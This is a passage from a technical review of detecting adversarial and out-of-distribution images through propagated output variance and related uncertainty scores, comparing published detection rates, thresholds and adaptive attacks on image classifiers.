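For one of the individual images shown in the 2020 study, an attack made the enVDP network classify a 2 as a 3, and the variances for both classes were much larger than those for the other eight. A detector needs this behaviour, but this is a single example.

Brightness explains a small part of the rise in average output variance. A perturbation at 7.5 dB has about 18% of the image's power, so if it is uncorrelated with the image, it raises the total variance after the first layer by about 18%, whereas the output variance at least doubled. The softmax is the more likely source, because it passes on far more of the logit variance when a prediction is undecided. An FGSM attack that leaves many images undecided between two classes would therefore raise the average sharply even if the logit variances stayed the same. An attack that continued until the wrong class reached a probability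 of 0.99 could bring the variance back down. Feinman and colleagues saw this happen to a sampled variance when they continued BIM past the first misclassification. The MNIST curves can't rule out the same effect for the propagated variance, because they were made with FGSM.

### The covariance pattern of a targeted attack

Dera and colleagues also examined the covariances between classes by averaging the absolute covariance matrices of all 10,000 MNIST test images in three conditions. For clean images, the off-diagonal entries were close to zero. Gaussian noise made them larger, with no regular pattern. When every image was attacked to look like a 3, the entries linking class 3 to all the other classes stood out. They write that this "clearly indicates that the model is under a targeted adversarial attack".

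The softmax formula would produce this pattern by itself. If the logits vary independently with variance V, the delta method gives the covariance between the probabilities of classes i and j as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j)\approx -V\,p_ip_j\Bigl(p_i+p_j-\sum_k p_k^2\Bigr).$$

The covariance between two classes is large in magnitude only when both have a substantial probability. For example, the network might assign an image of a 7 a probability of 0.98 for class 7 and 0.02 for class 3. With V = 1, the covariance between these classes is −0.0008. If an attack changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the covariance becomes −0.115, about 150 times larger. Class 3's covariance with the other eight classes stays at zero because their probabilities are zero.

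So a single attacked 7 would show one large covariance, between 7 and 3. An unaltered digit that looks like both would show the same thing. The full pattern appears only after averaging over many images of different digits that share one target. It could help an operator notice a mass attack on a batch of images, provided the attacker always chooses the same target class. If the targets varied, the pattern would spread over the whole matrix. Dera and colleagues give no detection rate for this pattern.

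### What can a variance above 0.25 mean?

*PremiUm-CNN* describes the output covariance as that of the softmax probabilities. But the average variances on clean MNIST images were 2.4 and 1.8, which can't be true variances of probabilities, because a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

The delta method is one explanation, because it replaces the softmax with a straight line that continues below 0 and above 1. In a two-class network at p = 0.5, the slope is 0.25, so a logit variance of 38 gives an estimated variance of 2.4, while the true variance of the probability would be about 0.19. A logit variance of 38 is not hard to reach, since 1,000 activations of size 1, each multiplied by a weight with variance 0.04, give 40. The explanation is less plausible for a confident prediction, because at p = 0.99 the logit variance would have to be about 24,500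 to give the same estimate.

Another possibility is that some reported values are variances of the logits, which have no upper limit. The loss in the 2019 paper uses the mean and covariance before the softmax, while the loss in the 2021 paper uses those after it. The 2021 loss cannot be computed as written, because it includes the logarithm of the determinant of the linearised covariance matrix, which is singular because softmax outputs always sum to 1. A working program has to alter the formula, for example by adding a small constant to each variance, and that may also affect the scale of the reported values.

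The loss can't account for the size of the values either. If the outputs are probabilities, the squared error is at most 1, so the variance that minimises the loss is also at most 1.

The number can still work as a detection score, but it isn't an error bar on a probability, and its scale may change from one trained network to the next. In the group's 2021 results, an average of 5 indicated an attack for exVDP on MNIST. In the group's later anomaly-detection study, a similar exVDP network trained for longer had an average of 5.52 on clean digits that it classified correctly, so a threshold taken from the first network would have been useless on the second.

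### Two ways to set the threshold

In *Self-Assessment and Robust Anomaly Detection with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), Carannante, Dera and colleagues went beyond curves by proposing two thresholds for raising an alarm. Both apply to the output variance of the predicted class.

The static threshold is the average variance of the clean test images that the network classifies correctly. The detector flags any input with a higher variance. Setting this threshold requires no examples of attacks or corruption, but the designer can't choose the false positive rate. That rate depends on the shape of the variance distribution, so it will differ between networks. If the variances are symmetric around their average, the detector flags half of the correctly classified clean images. If nine images have a variance of 1 and a tenth has a variance of 11, the average is 2 and the detector flags only one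 in ten.

To set the statistical threshold, Carannante and colleagues added Gaussian noise or FGSM perturbations of increasing strength to the test images. They compared the variances at each level with those of the clean images using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired measurements have shifted consistently in one direction. The threshold is the average variance at which the rise becomes significant at the 99% level.

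| Network | MNIST, static | MNIST, statistical | CIFAR-10, static | CIFAR-10, statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exVDP | 5.52 | 10.21 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| unVDP | 2.03 | 3.63 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| enVDP | 2.68 | 4.12 | 0.004 | 0.0059 |
| Dropout (sampled) | 0.000066 | 0.00017 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Statistical significance is an odd basis for an alarm because it depends on the number of test images. An average shift of 0.03 standard deviations is significant at this level with 10,000 images, but with 100 images the shift has to be roughly ten times larger. A designer with more test data would therefore tend to get a lower threshold and more false alarms from the same network. Setting the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate on clean images would avoid this.

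Both thresholds also come from the test images, and they are evaluated on corrupted versions of the same test sets. This is a minor flaw for the static threshold, since one average over thousands of images leaves little room for overfitting. The statistical threshold has a more serious problem because it requires noisy or attacked examples in advance, and a defender doesn't know what an attacker will do.

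### Catch rates on corrupted images

Carannante and colleagues tested the alarms on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, public collections of the ordinary test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog, rotation and impulse noise. They pooled 1,000 images of each kind, then counted how many of the misclassified images and how many of the correctly classified ones each alarm flagged.

| Network | Misclassified images flagged, MNIST-C | Misclassified images flagged, CIFAR-10-C | Correct images flagged, MNIST-C | Correct images flagged, CIFAR-10-C |
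|---|---|---|---|---|
| exVDP | 82% | 90% | 25% | 31% |
| unVDP | 84% | 90% | 23% | 32% |
| enVDP | 84% | 84% | 23% | 32% |
| Dropout (sampled) | 40% | 51% | 34% | 46% |
| Bayes by Backprop (sampled) | 35% | – | 26% | – |

The density-propagation networks caught 82 to 90% of the misclassified images and flagged 23 to 32% of the correct ones. Dropout caught 40 to 51% of the misclassified images. There is one pair of rates per network and dataset and no ROC curve, although the two thresholds for exVDP on MNIST differ by a factor of almost two. As a rough guide, if the scores in each group followed Gaussians of equal width, these rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.89 for unVDP on MNIST-C and 0.54 for dropout.

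The score clearly carries information about errors, but it is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to analytic propagation. Dropout did barely better than chance, since flagging 34% of images at random would catch 34% of the errors, so it is a poor baseline. Sampling noise probably isn't the main cause of dropout's weak result, because a variance from 20 passes has a standard error of about 32%, and Feinman and colleagues found that dropout's sampled variance responded quite strongly to several attacks. The networks also trained with different losses, and only the density-propagation loss rewards a large variance on wrong answers. A better comparison would draw random weights from the trained exVDP network, compute the sampled variance, and see whether the analytic variance finds more errors than the sampled variance does.

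The study also doesn't compare the propagated logit variance with the network's own softmax confidence. Unconfident predictions get a larger variance anyway, so flagging low-confidence predictions might catch many of the same errors with no extra computation. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the propagated variance adds.

The bigger limitation for adversarial examples is that the detector was scored on catching misclassifications rather than attacks. Flagging an image that an attacker altered without changing the label therefore counts as a false alarm, although an evaluation of attack detection should count it as a success. The catch rates also come from blur, fog and similar damage that wasn't designed to fool the network. The study's evidence on attacks consists of average variance curves under targeted and untargeted FGSM. On those curves, misclassified images had a much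 higher average variance than correctly classified ones for all three density-propagation networks, while the gap was negligible for the two sampled methods. This is encouraging for simple attacks, but it does not give the share of successful attacks that either threshold would catch.

The same study reports that the alarms flagged most images from Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, which are out-of-distribution inputs.

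### What the alarm rate means in use

The value of an alarm that catches 84% of errors with a 23% false alarm rate depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a network receives 10,000 images and misclassifies 100 of them. The alarm flags 84 of those errors, along with 2,277 of the 9,900 correctly classified images. An operator would have to review all 2,361 flagged images, almost a quarter of the total, and would find an error in about one of every 28.

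However, the network misclassifies only 16 of the 7,639 unflagged images, so the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Flagging could be worthwhile if a slower but more accurate system can easily recheck the flagged images. It would not work as a security alarm that calls a person for every flagged image.

A larger share of the alarms are right when errors are common. If the network misclassifies 20% of its inputs, as it might when a camera is badly out of focus, about 48% of the alarms are right. The 23% false-alarm rate comes from corrupted digits, and the rate is likely lower on clean images, which would also raise the share. Attacks could be much rarer than 1 in 100 inputs, and an attacker who can try many images needs only one to get past the alarm.

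### Later tests and uses

The group's most direct follow-up, *TRustworthy Uncertainty Propagation for Sequential Time-Series Analysis in RNNs* (Dera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), applied the delta-method version to recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier steps. The tasks included forecasting weather and power consumption and classifying heartbeats and road traffic.

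The SNR at which the average variance first became significantly higher than on clean data differed greatly between tasks. For one type of network, the analytic variance in the power task rose significantly under attack at 36 dB, when the forecast error had increased only from 0.5 to 0.6. In the weather task, the rise became significant only at 8 dB, by which point the error had grown about eightfold, from 0.024 to 0.2. Two methods that estimated the variance from 20 sampled passes showed no significant rise in the weather task.

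These experiments added BIM, which should be stronger than FGSM because it takes many small steps. But it took up to 100 steps of size 1, while the largest allowed change was at most 0.2, and only 0.005 in the traffic task. Each step was therefore big enough to cross the whole permitted range, so BIM lost the advantage of small steps. The results fit this explanation. On the traffic data, the accuracy of one density-propagation network under the two stronger targeted attacks was 49.4% and 43.5%, whether the attacks used FGSM or BIM. In the power task, BIM was slightly weaker than FGSM against the same type of network. The BIM results therefore add little evidence about strong attacks.

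*Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning* (2023) and *Dynamic Continual Learning* (2025) later applied this kind of training to continual learning, where a network must learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. The 2023 paper saves computation by propagating only the variances instead of the large covariance matrices, and acknowledges that this makes the variances less accurate. A detector built this way would need its own tests, since the results on corrupted images came from networks that kept those matrices.

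Petersen and colleagues offer some independent support for the claim about robustness. They trained MNIST networks while propagating input uncertainty analytically, which made the networks withstand Gaussian noise and PGD better than conventionally trained ones. Training with small input variances worked best against random noise, while larger variances worked best against PGD. Petersen and colleagues measured how often the networks kept the correct label, so their results don't show whether the variance of a successfully attacked image would stand out.

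## Do other tests based on the spread of activations work better?

Two other methods detect attacks from the spread of a network's activations, but neither uses propagated variance as its score. Minimum-uncertainty detection (2019) scores one image at a time and separates attacked images from clean ones only moderately well. USAD (June 2026) tests images in batches and detected almost every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. Much of its advantage comes from combining evidence across the batch, and that advantage shrinks when most of the batch is clean.

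### Choosing the dropout that leaves the least variance

The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues drops every unit with the same probability. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, instead choose the probabilities separately for each image, so that the output varies as little as possible. They flag the image if the output still varies too much. The method works on an already trained network.

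If U(x; p) is the output's uncertainty on image x when p sets the dropout, the test is

$$\min_p U(x;p)\le\tau\;\Rightarrow\;\text{clean},\qquad \min_p U(x;p)>\tau\;\Rightarrow\;\text{adversarial}.$$

The minimisation brings more clean images below the threshold τ, which reduces false alarms. It also lowers the uncertainty of attacked images, so the detector improves only if their uncertainty falls by less than that of clean images. If the minimisation halved the uncertainty of every image, the ROC curve would not change. Sheikholeslami and colleagues expect a smaller drop for attacked images because they assume these lie away from natural images, where the network is unstable. They have not proved this and rely on experiments.

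To drop units in a layer, the method makes C draws with replacement, picking unit i with probability $p_i$ each time, and keeps every unit picked at least once. Unit i therefore survives with probability $\pi_i=1-(1-p_i)^C$. The method divides surviving activations by $\pi_i$ to leave the average unchanged. Even clean images look uncertain if there are too few draws, while with very many, almost nothing is dropped and no image looks uncertain.

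A layer can have hundreds of thousands of units, so searching over all the probabilities at once is impractical. Sheikholeslami and colleagues use tangent lines, as in the delta method, to break the problem into layers. Take a network with hidden totals $v=W_1x$, logits $u=W_2\,g(v)$ and output $y=\mathrm{softmax}(u)$, and let T be the sum of the variances of a layer's units. Then, to first order,

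$$T(y)\le\lambda_1T(u),\qquad T(u)\le T\bigl(W_2\,g(\bar v)\bigr)+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\;T(v).$$

Here $\bar v$ is the mean of v, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are sums of squared slopes of the softmax and the activation function, and $\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The first term of the second bound is the variance that dropout in the second layer adds, and the second term is the first layer's variance after amplification. Sheikholeslami and colleagues then ignore how the second layer's dropout affects the amplification, which lets them minimise each layer's own variance separately. For a layer with trained weights W and incoming activations $x_i$, that variance is at most

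$$\lVert W\rVert^2\sum_i x_i^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right),$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the most that the weights can stretch any input.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1, and C is 2. Equal probabilities keep each unit 75% of the time, and the sum is 3.33. Drawing the larger unit three times as often lowers the sum to 1.89, close to the minimum of 1.84. But if both activations were 2.24, which gives the same total of squares, equal probabilities would already be optimal and the sum would stay at 3.33. The minimisation therefore lowers the sum most when a few units carry most of the activation. This step would favour clean images only if attacks spread activation more evenly across units, which Sheikholeslami and colleagues don't measure. The bound also reduces all the weights to a single number, so a large activation counts as important even if its outgoing weights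 are close to zero.

With few draws, the best $p_i$ is proportional to the size of the activation. An earlier defence, stochastic activation pruning, used the same rule as a heuristic. The exact solution requires searching for one number per layer.

The detector uses formulas only for the dropout probabilities. It runs the ordinary network once to get the activations, computes the probabilities, and then runs the network 20 times with random dropout. Its score is the mutual information between those runs, the measure of disagreement that Smith and Gal studied, so the uncertainty is estimated by sampling rather than analytically.

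### How well it separates attacked images

Sheikholeslami and colleagues tested the detector on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer one for larger photographs of cats and dogs. They counted only attacks that changed a correct label to a wrong one. The table gives AUROC, and its first three rows are for changes of up to 20/255. The momentum method is a version of BIM that smooths its direction over successive steps. The last row pools seven attack settings, including weaker versions of the first three attacks.

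| Attack | CIFAR-10: minimum uncertainty | CIFAR-10: activation pruning | CIFAR-10: uniform dropout | Cats and dogs: minimum uncertainty | Cats and dogs: activation pruning | Cats and dogs: uniform dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.887 | 0.853 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Momentum | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| BIM | 0.656 | 0.693 | 0.680 | 0.707 | 0.671 | 0.596 |
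| Carlini-Wagner | 0.816 | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.638 | 0.631 |
| All seven settings | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.717 | 0.704 | 0.671 | 0.661 |

Choosing the probabilities usually helps, but by only about 0.04 over uniform dropout in the pooled rows. Even that difference may slightly overstate the benefit. On CIFAR-10 the best setting for uniform dropout was usually 0.1, the smallest value in the search, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

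The detector does best against FGSM, which left the CIFAR-10 network with 57% accuracy, and worst against BIM, which left it with 5%. Both simpler methods beat it against BIM on CIFAR-10. Larger BIM changes were also slightly harder to detect than smaller ones, with an AUROC of 0.656 at 20/255 and 0.670 at 10/255. This may be because BIM drives the network to make confident mistakes, which limit the mutual information.

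The pooled row is the best guide to practical use because it uses one setting for all the attacks. In the other rows, Sheikholeslami and colleagues tuned the location and amount of dropout separately for each attack. If clean and attacked scores followed Gaussians of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would catch about 26% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%.

They also attacked the cats-and-dogs network with an adaptive version of FGSM, which added a penalty on the variance of the dropout outputs, estimated from 50 runs. Increasing the penalty's weight made the attack fool the classifier less often and only slightly lowered the AUROC of minimum-uncertainty detection. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an iterative attack could first change the label and then use its remaining steps to lower the variance.

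### Comparing a batch with clean images

USAD compares a batch of recent queries with a reference set of clean images. The approach goes back to *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used a statistical test to check whether adversarial examples come from outside the training distribution. According to *Adversarial Examples*, that test needed at least 50 to 100 examples from each attack and class.

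Later tests mostly kept its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the average features of two sets after a nonlinear transformation. Zhou and colleagues found that one such test detected 91% of batches of 100 attacked images but only 59% of batches of 20. They argue that attacks often change the spread of the features more than the average, and built USAD from two measures of spread.

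The first, variance discrepancy, uses the activations f(x) just before the output layer. It scores the similarity of two images as $\ell(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2/b^2)$, which is 1 for identical activations and near 0 for distant ones, with b setting the scale. The spread S of a set is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, and the discrepancy between the reference set X and the query batch Y is

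$$\mathrm{VD}=\bigl(S(X)-S(Y)\bigr)^2.$$

If the average similarity is 0.8 among the clean images and 0.6 among the queries, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4 and VD is 0.04. Because the difference is squared, a batch can trigger the test by being either too tightly clustered or too dispersed. This is useful because it isn't settled whether attacks increase or decrease the spread. Zhou and colleagues measured a markedly larger spread in attacked batches, but Wang and colleagues found that the feature means of attacked images were closer together.

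The second measure, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), is closer to propagated variance. For each image, Zhou and colleagues make 200 copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/255, run them through the network, and compute the covariance matrix of the resulting features. For small noise this matrix is approximately $\sigma^2JJ^\top$, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and J is the Jacobian of the features. An analytic method that propagates input uncertainty estimates the same matrix without sampling. PCD then applies MMD to the two sets of matrices, so it can respond to any difference from clean images, including lower sensitivity to noise.

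Zhou and colleagues expect attacked images to be more sensitive because they lie near a decision boundary. In a two-dimensional toy classifier, PCD rose from 0 to 1.64 as the queries' distance from the boundary fell from 0.5 to 0.02, while VD stayed near zero. This requires the toy classifier to be steeper near its boundary. The evidence from CIFAR-10 attacks at 1/255 is weaker. FGSM images lay closest to the boundary, and PCD detected them most often.

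USAD combines the two measures into one number. It gives less weight to a measure that varies a lot between clean batches and accounts for any correlation between the two measures.

### The permutation test

To set the threshold, USAD pools the reference images and the queries, shuffles them into two new groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. If the queries are clean, the real grouping is equivalent to a random one, so its statistic should not be unusually large. With 100 shuffles and a 5% significance level, USAD flags the batch only if at most four of the shuffled statistics are as large as the real one. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% and requires no examples of attacks.

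The guarantee applies to each batch separately, so a service that receives a million clean queries in batches of ten would run 100,000 tests and could expect up to 5,000 false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that the queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the reference images. Ten photographs of the same dog from one user would break that assumption, and their unusually small spread might trigger the test.

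### Detection with ten queries, and in mixed batches

The table gives each test's power, the share of attacked batches it flagged. The network is an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacks change its input images by up to 4/255. The first three columns of results use ordinary PGD and the last two use an adaptive version.

| Test | 10 attacked images | 50 images, 60% clean | 50 images, 80% clean | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, adaptive |
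|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MMD test | 0.752 | 0.548 | 0.096 | – | – |
| VD alone | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.186 | 0.614 |
| PCD alone | 0.486 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.388 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

With ten attacked images, USAD beats the best MMD test by 24.8 percentage points. VD accounts for this whole gain, since it reaches 1.000 on its own. The PGD attack took only five steps, so this is a fairly mild test. Smaller changes were harder to detect, even with 50 queries. At 1/255, USAD flagged 66% of PGD batches and 30% of AutoAttack batches. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, it flagged 22% of PGD batches at 1/255 and 99% at 4/255.

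Adding PCD makes detection worse in mixed batches. When 80% of the images are clean, VD alone detects 78% of the batches and USAD only 35%, probably because PCD adds mostly noise. In a separate test with changes of up to 8/255 and 100 reference images, Zhou and colleagues reduced the share of attacked images further. With 10% of the images attacked, USAD's power rose from 0.65 with 50 queries to 0.96 with 1,000. With 5% attacked, it reached only 0.40 with 1,000 queries, and with 2% it stayed around 0.1 or below.

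Their analysis explains why larger batches help so little. Detecting an attack on half the share of queries requires about four times the effective sample size. For n reference images and m queries, that size is nm/(n + m). With 100 reference images, it is 33 for 50 queries and 91 for 1,000, and it can never exceed 100, so a defender would also have to enlarge the reference set. An attacker can evade the test by sending one adversarial image for every 49 ordinary ones.

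The test also doesn't identify which images in a flagged batch are adversarial. USAD can rank the images by how much each contributed to the statistic, but it offers no guarantee about individual images. Discarding flagged batches would throw away clean images too. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) name this loss of information as a limitation of this family of methods in *One Stone, Two Birds*.

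### An attacker who knows about USAD

For the adaptive results in the table, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The attack used PGD to maximise the classification loss minus the detection statistic. With ten queries, VD's power fell from 1.000 to 0.186, while PCD lost much less. USAD kept 0.818, presumably because its attacker had to suppress both signals. With 20 queries, USAD's power rose back to 0.998.

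The attack could have been stronger, because its objective gives the detection statistic a fixed weight of 1 and a determined attacker would tune that weight. In another experiment, an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack optimised each image for 200 steps, and USAD detected only 44.8% of batches of 50. PFD, a recent detector that examines images individually, caught none of the images from the version of the attack aimed at it.

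Evasion may not explain the whole fall to 44.8%. The average Euclidean size of these changes was 0.072, less than half the smallest size in the other Euclidean tests (0.19), so there was less to detect. Testing an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack of the same size would separate the two effects, but Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test. The cause hardly matters to the attacker, because the images fooled the classifier and more than half of the batches went undetected.

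### Harmless changes can trigger it too

Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of clean test images for the same classes, to measure how often a harmless shift causes false alarms. PCD flagged 7.8% of batches of these images and VD flagged 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%.

When the thresholds were raised until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, both measures still detected over 99% of PGD batches. But CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles CIFAR-10, and the PGD batches consisted entirely of attacked images. A change of camera or season could shift the features much more, and a batch with only a few attacked images would shift them much less, so harmless and adversarial shifts could overlap in size. Choosing a threshold this way also requires examples of the harmless shift, and the permutation test's guarantee no longer applies directly.

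### One image or a batch

The results of the two designs are not directly comparable, because combining scores across a batch of images can make even a mediocre score look strong. For example, minimum-uncertainty detection reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the pooled CIFAR-10 attacks. Under the equal-width Gaussian assumption, this means that attacked images score one standard deviation higher than clean ones on average. Averaging ten independent scores divides the standard deviation by √10, which widens the gap to about 3.2 standard deviations. At a 5% false alarm rate, the score would then catch about 93% of batches of ten, compared with 26% of single images, provided that all ten images are adversarial. A propagated variance could benefit from averaging in the same way.

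*Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) combines features of both designs. Its detector runs a Bayesian network several times on one image and measures how far the resulting distribution of hidden activations lies from that of training images in the predicted class. It needs clean reference images but only one query image. Like USAD, it measures how unusual the distribution is, not just how large its variance is, so activations that vary too little could also raise the score.

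The designs also differ in what the defender must know about attacks. USAD sets its threshold using only clean images, although the defender needs access to the network's internal activations. Minimum-uncertainty detection needs no attacked images in theory, but Sheikholeslami and colleagues used them to choose where to apply dropout and how much. A defender facing an unknown attack can't tune it that way.

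Both designs rely on repeated runs, which analytic propagation might replace. For 50 reference images and 50 queries from CIFAR-10, VD takes 0.016 seconds. USAD takes 0.132 seconds, mostly because PCD requires noisy copies. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 features before its output layer, so computing J would take about 64 passes per image instead of 200. For minimum-uncertainty detection, the dropout variance could be propagated by formula once the probabilities are fixed, as Postels and colleagues did for ordinary dropout. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Sheikholeslami and colleagues tried an analytic score, so their detection rates apply only to the sampled versions and, for VD, to a spread across images.

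## Does the propagated variance flag out-of-distribution inputs?

Propagated variance rises, on average, when unfamiliar images look very different from the training data. Density-propagation networks trained on handwritten digits gave pictures of clothing about 30 to 40 times the average variance they gave digits. But telling clothing from digits is easy, and the published averages don't give a detection rate. Nobody appears to have tested variance propagated through a whole network on the harder current benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images closely resemble the training images.

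### Far from the training data

Variance propagated from uncertain weights should tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, because the network's outputs on them can depend on weights that the training data left uncertain. Variance propagated from input uncertainty may not be larger, because it measures how steep the network is around an input, and a network can be flat far from its training data.

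Take a network with a single input x, whose training data all lie between 0 and 1. Its output is

$$y=w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

and both weights have a mean of 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 over the training range and stays at 1 for any larger x. If the weights are fixed and x has a small noise variance s², the output variance is about s² at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 50. A detector that flags high variance would give the unfamiliar input the lower score. If instead x is exact and each weight has an independent variance of 0.01, the output variance is 0.0025 at x = 0.5 and 0.01 × (50² + 49²), or about 49, at x = 50.

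Weight uncertainty can also fail to flag an out-of-distribution input. If the output were w·ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU would output zero at x = 50, so the uncertainty in w would add nothing to the output variance.

Training can make input uncertainty more useful for flagging out-of-distribution inputs. Petersen and colleagues argue that training with a loss that includes the output variance makes the network less sensitive to input changes around the training data, while the variance on unseen data tends to be larger. The variance can still be small on some unseen data, because the network may happen to be insensitive there too.

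The softmax can hide a rise in the logit variance for out-of-distribution inputs, as it does for confident attacks. Far enough out in one direction, the units of a ReLU network stop switching on or off, so a logit's mean and standard deviation both grow roughly in proportion to the distance t. Suppose a two-class network has a logit with mean 10t and standard deviation 5t. The logit variance, 25t², keeps growing, but the delta method gives a probability variance that shrinks towards zero. The exact probability variance approaches 0.022, because the logit is negative about 2.3% of the time.

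### Clothing and house numbers

Carannante and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and their CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the average variance of the predicted class. The averages for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images include only correctly classified images, and they also serve as the static thresholds.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Ratio | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Ratio |
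|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exVDP | 5.52 | 163.57 | 30 | 0.036 | 0.269 | 7.5 |
| unVDP | 2.03 | 80.93 | 40 | 0.036 | 0.196 | 5.4 |
| enVDP | 2.68 | 75.47 | 28 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 3.0 |
| Dropout (sampled) | 0.000066 | 0.0019 | 29 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| Bayes by Backprop (sampled) | 0.0000098 | 0.000059 | 6 | – | – | – |

The average variance rose for every network, including those that estimate variance by sampling. On clothing, dropout's ratio was about as large as exVDP's, so this comparison doesn't show an advantage for analytic variance. However, the density-propagation networks had larger ratios on house numbers.

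As with the average variances under attack, a minority of images with very large variances could produce even a 30-fold gap, so we can't tell from the averages how many images a detector would catch.

Carannante and colleagues also counted the images above each threshold but show the counts only as a bar chart. They describe the number of flagged unfamiliar images as very high and the number of false alarms as very low, except for dropout on CIFAR-10. The chart's scale ends at 8,000 images, so if they used all 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images, no network flagged more than 80% of them.

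Part of the rise in variance on clothing images probably comes from their brightness. The average squared pixel value is about 0.21 in Fashion-MNIST and 0.11 in MNIST, which by itself would almost double the logit variance in a ReLU network with small biases. The softmax could account for much of the rest, because lower confidence on clothing would alone make the output variance much larger. Ordinary softmax confidence might then detect the clothing just as well.

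*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that softmax confidence separated SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.939 on a wide residual network. A deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks, reached 0.960, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.984. A propagated variance would have to do very well on this pair to add anything.

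### Unseen letters

Petersen and colleagues tested input uncertainty on a mixture of 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 handwritten letters from EMNIST. The network had learned only digits, so any answer it gave for a letter was wrong and it should have abstained. They ranked the images by certainty and measured the error rate as the network answered more of them. They summarised the result as the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve. A lower value is better, and they give 12.5% as the value for a perfect predictor.

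The method propagated pixel noise with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 to the logits, then computed the probability that each logit exceeds each of the others. An image's uncertainty score was the entropy of these pairwise probabilities.

| Uncertainty score | Ordinary training | Training with propagated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| Pairwise probabilities, Gaussian noise | 20.4% | 19.0% |
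| Pairwise probabilities, Cauchy noise | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Propagating Gaussian noise improved on softmax entropy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Cauchy noise did better, but a Cauchy distribution has no variance. All of these scores also depend on the differences between the mean logits, so the test doesn't show how well the variance alone would detect letters. Some letters, such as O and I, look like digits, and no detector could be expected to catch all of those.

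The Dirichlet output of Gast and Roth did much worse than softmax entropy on the ordinarily trained network, at 32.0%. It improved to 19.2% with exact moments on a network trained for it. A variance score that works on one network may therefore be harmful on another trained differently.

Wright and colleagues mention out-of-distribution detection as a use for networks that represent uncertainty, but they didn't test it. Their experiments covered noisy inputs and nine regression datasets.

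### Related Bayesian methods

The strongest evidence for an analytic treatment comes from a method that linearises the whole network at once. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) compared two ways of making predictions from an estimated weight distribution. One sampled weights and ran the original network with them. The other replaced the network with a linear approximation in the weights. The linearised version detected unfamiliar images best and the sampled version worst on all three dataset pairs: MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, the reverse, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN.

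Linearizing the network in its weights gives the logit covariance $JSJ^\top$, where $S$ is the covariance of the weights and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. This is the delta method, and it keeps the correlations that diagonal propagation drops. However, the detection score was the entropy of the prediction, so the result again partly reflected confidence.

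*Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) makes only the final layer's weights random, so the variance passes through only one layer. Its main version detected unfamiliar images better than SNGP, another single-pass method, when trained on CIFAR-10, and about equally well when trained on CIFAR-100. The tests used SVHN as the far dataset and the other CIFAR dataset as the near one. CIFAR-100 is hard to tell from CIFAR-10 because both consist of small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects.

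A better weight distribution may not solve the problem. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method meant to closely approximate the exact Bayesian distribution. After training on CIFAR-10, this method detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.857, about the same as the 0.858 of ODIN, which adjusts the softmax scores of an ordinary network. On SVHN images, which are easier to detect, its AUROC was only 0.881, compared with 0.967 for ODIN. Any such weakness in the weight distribution would also affect analytic propagation.

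### Harder benchmarks

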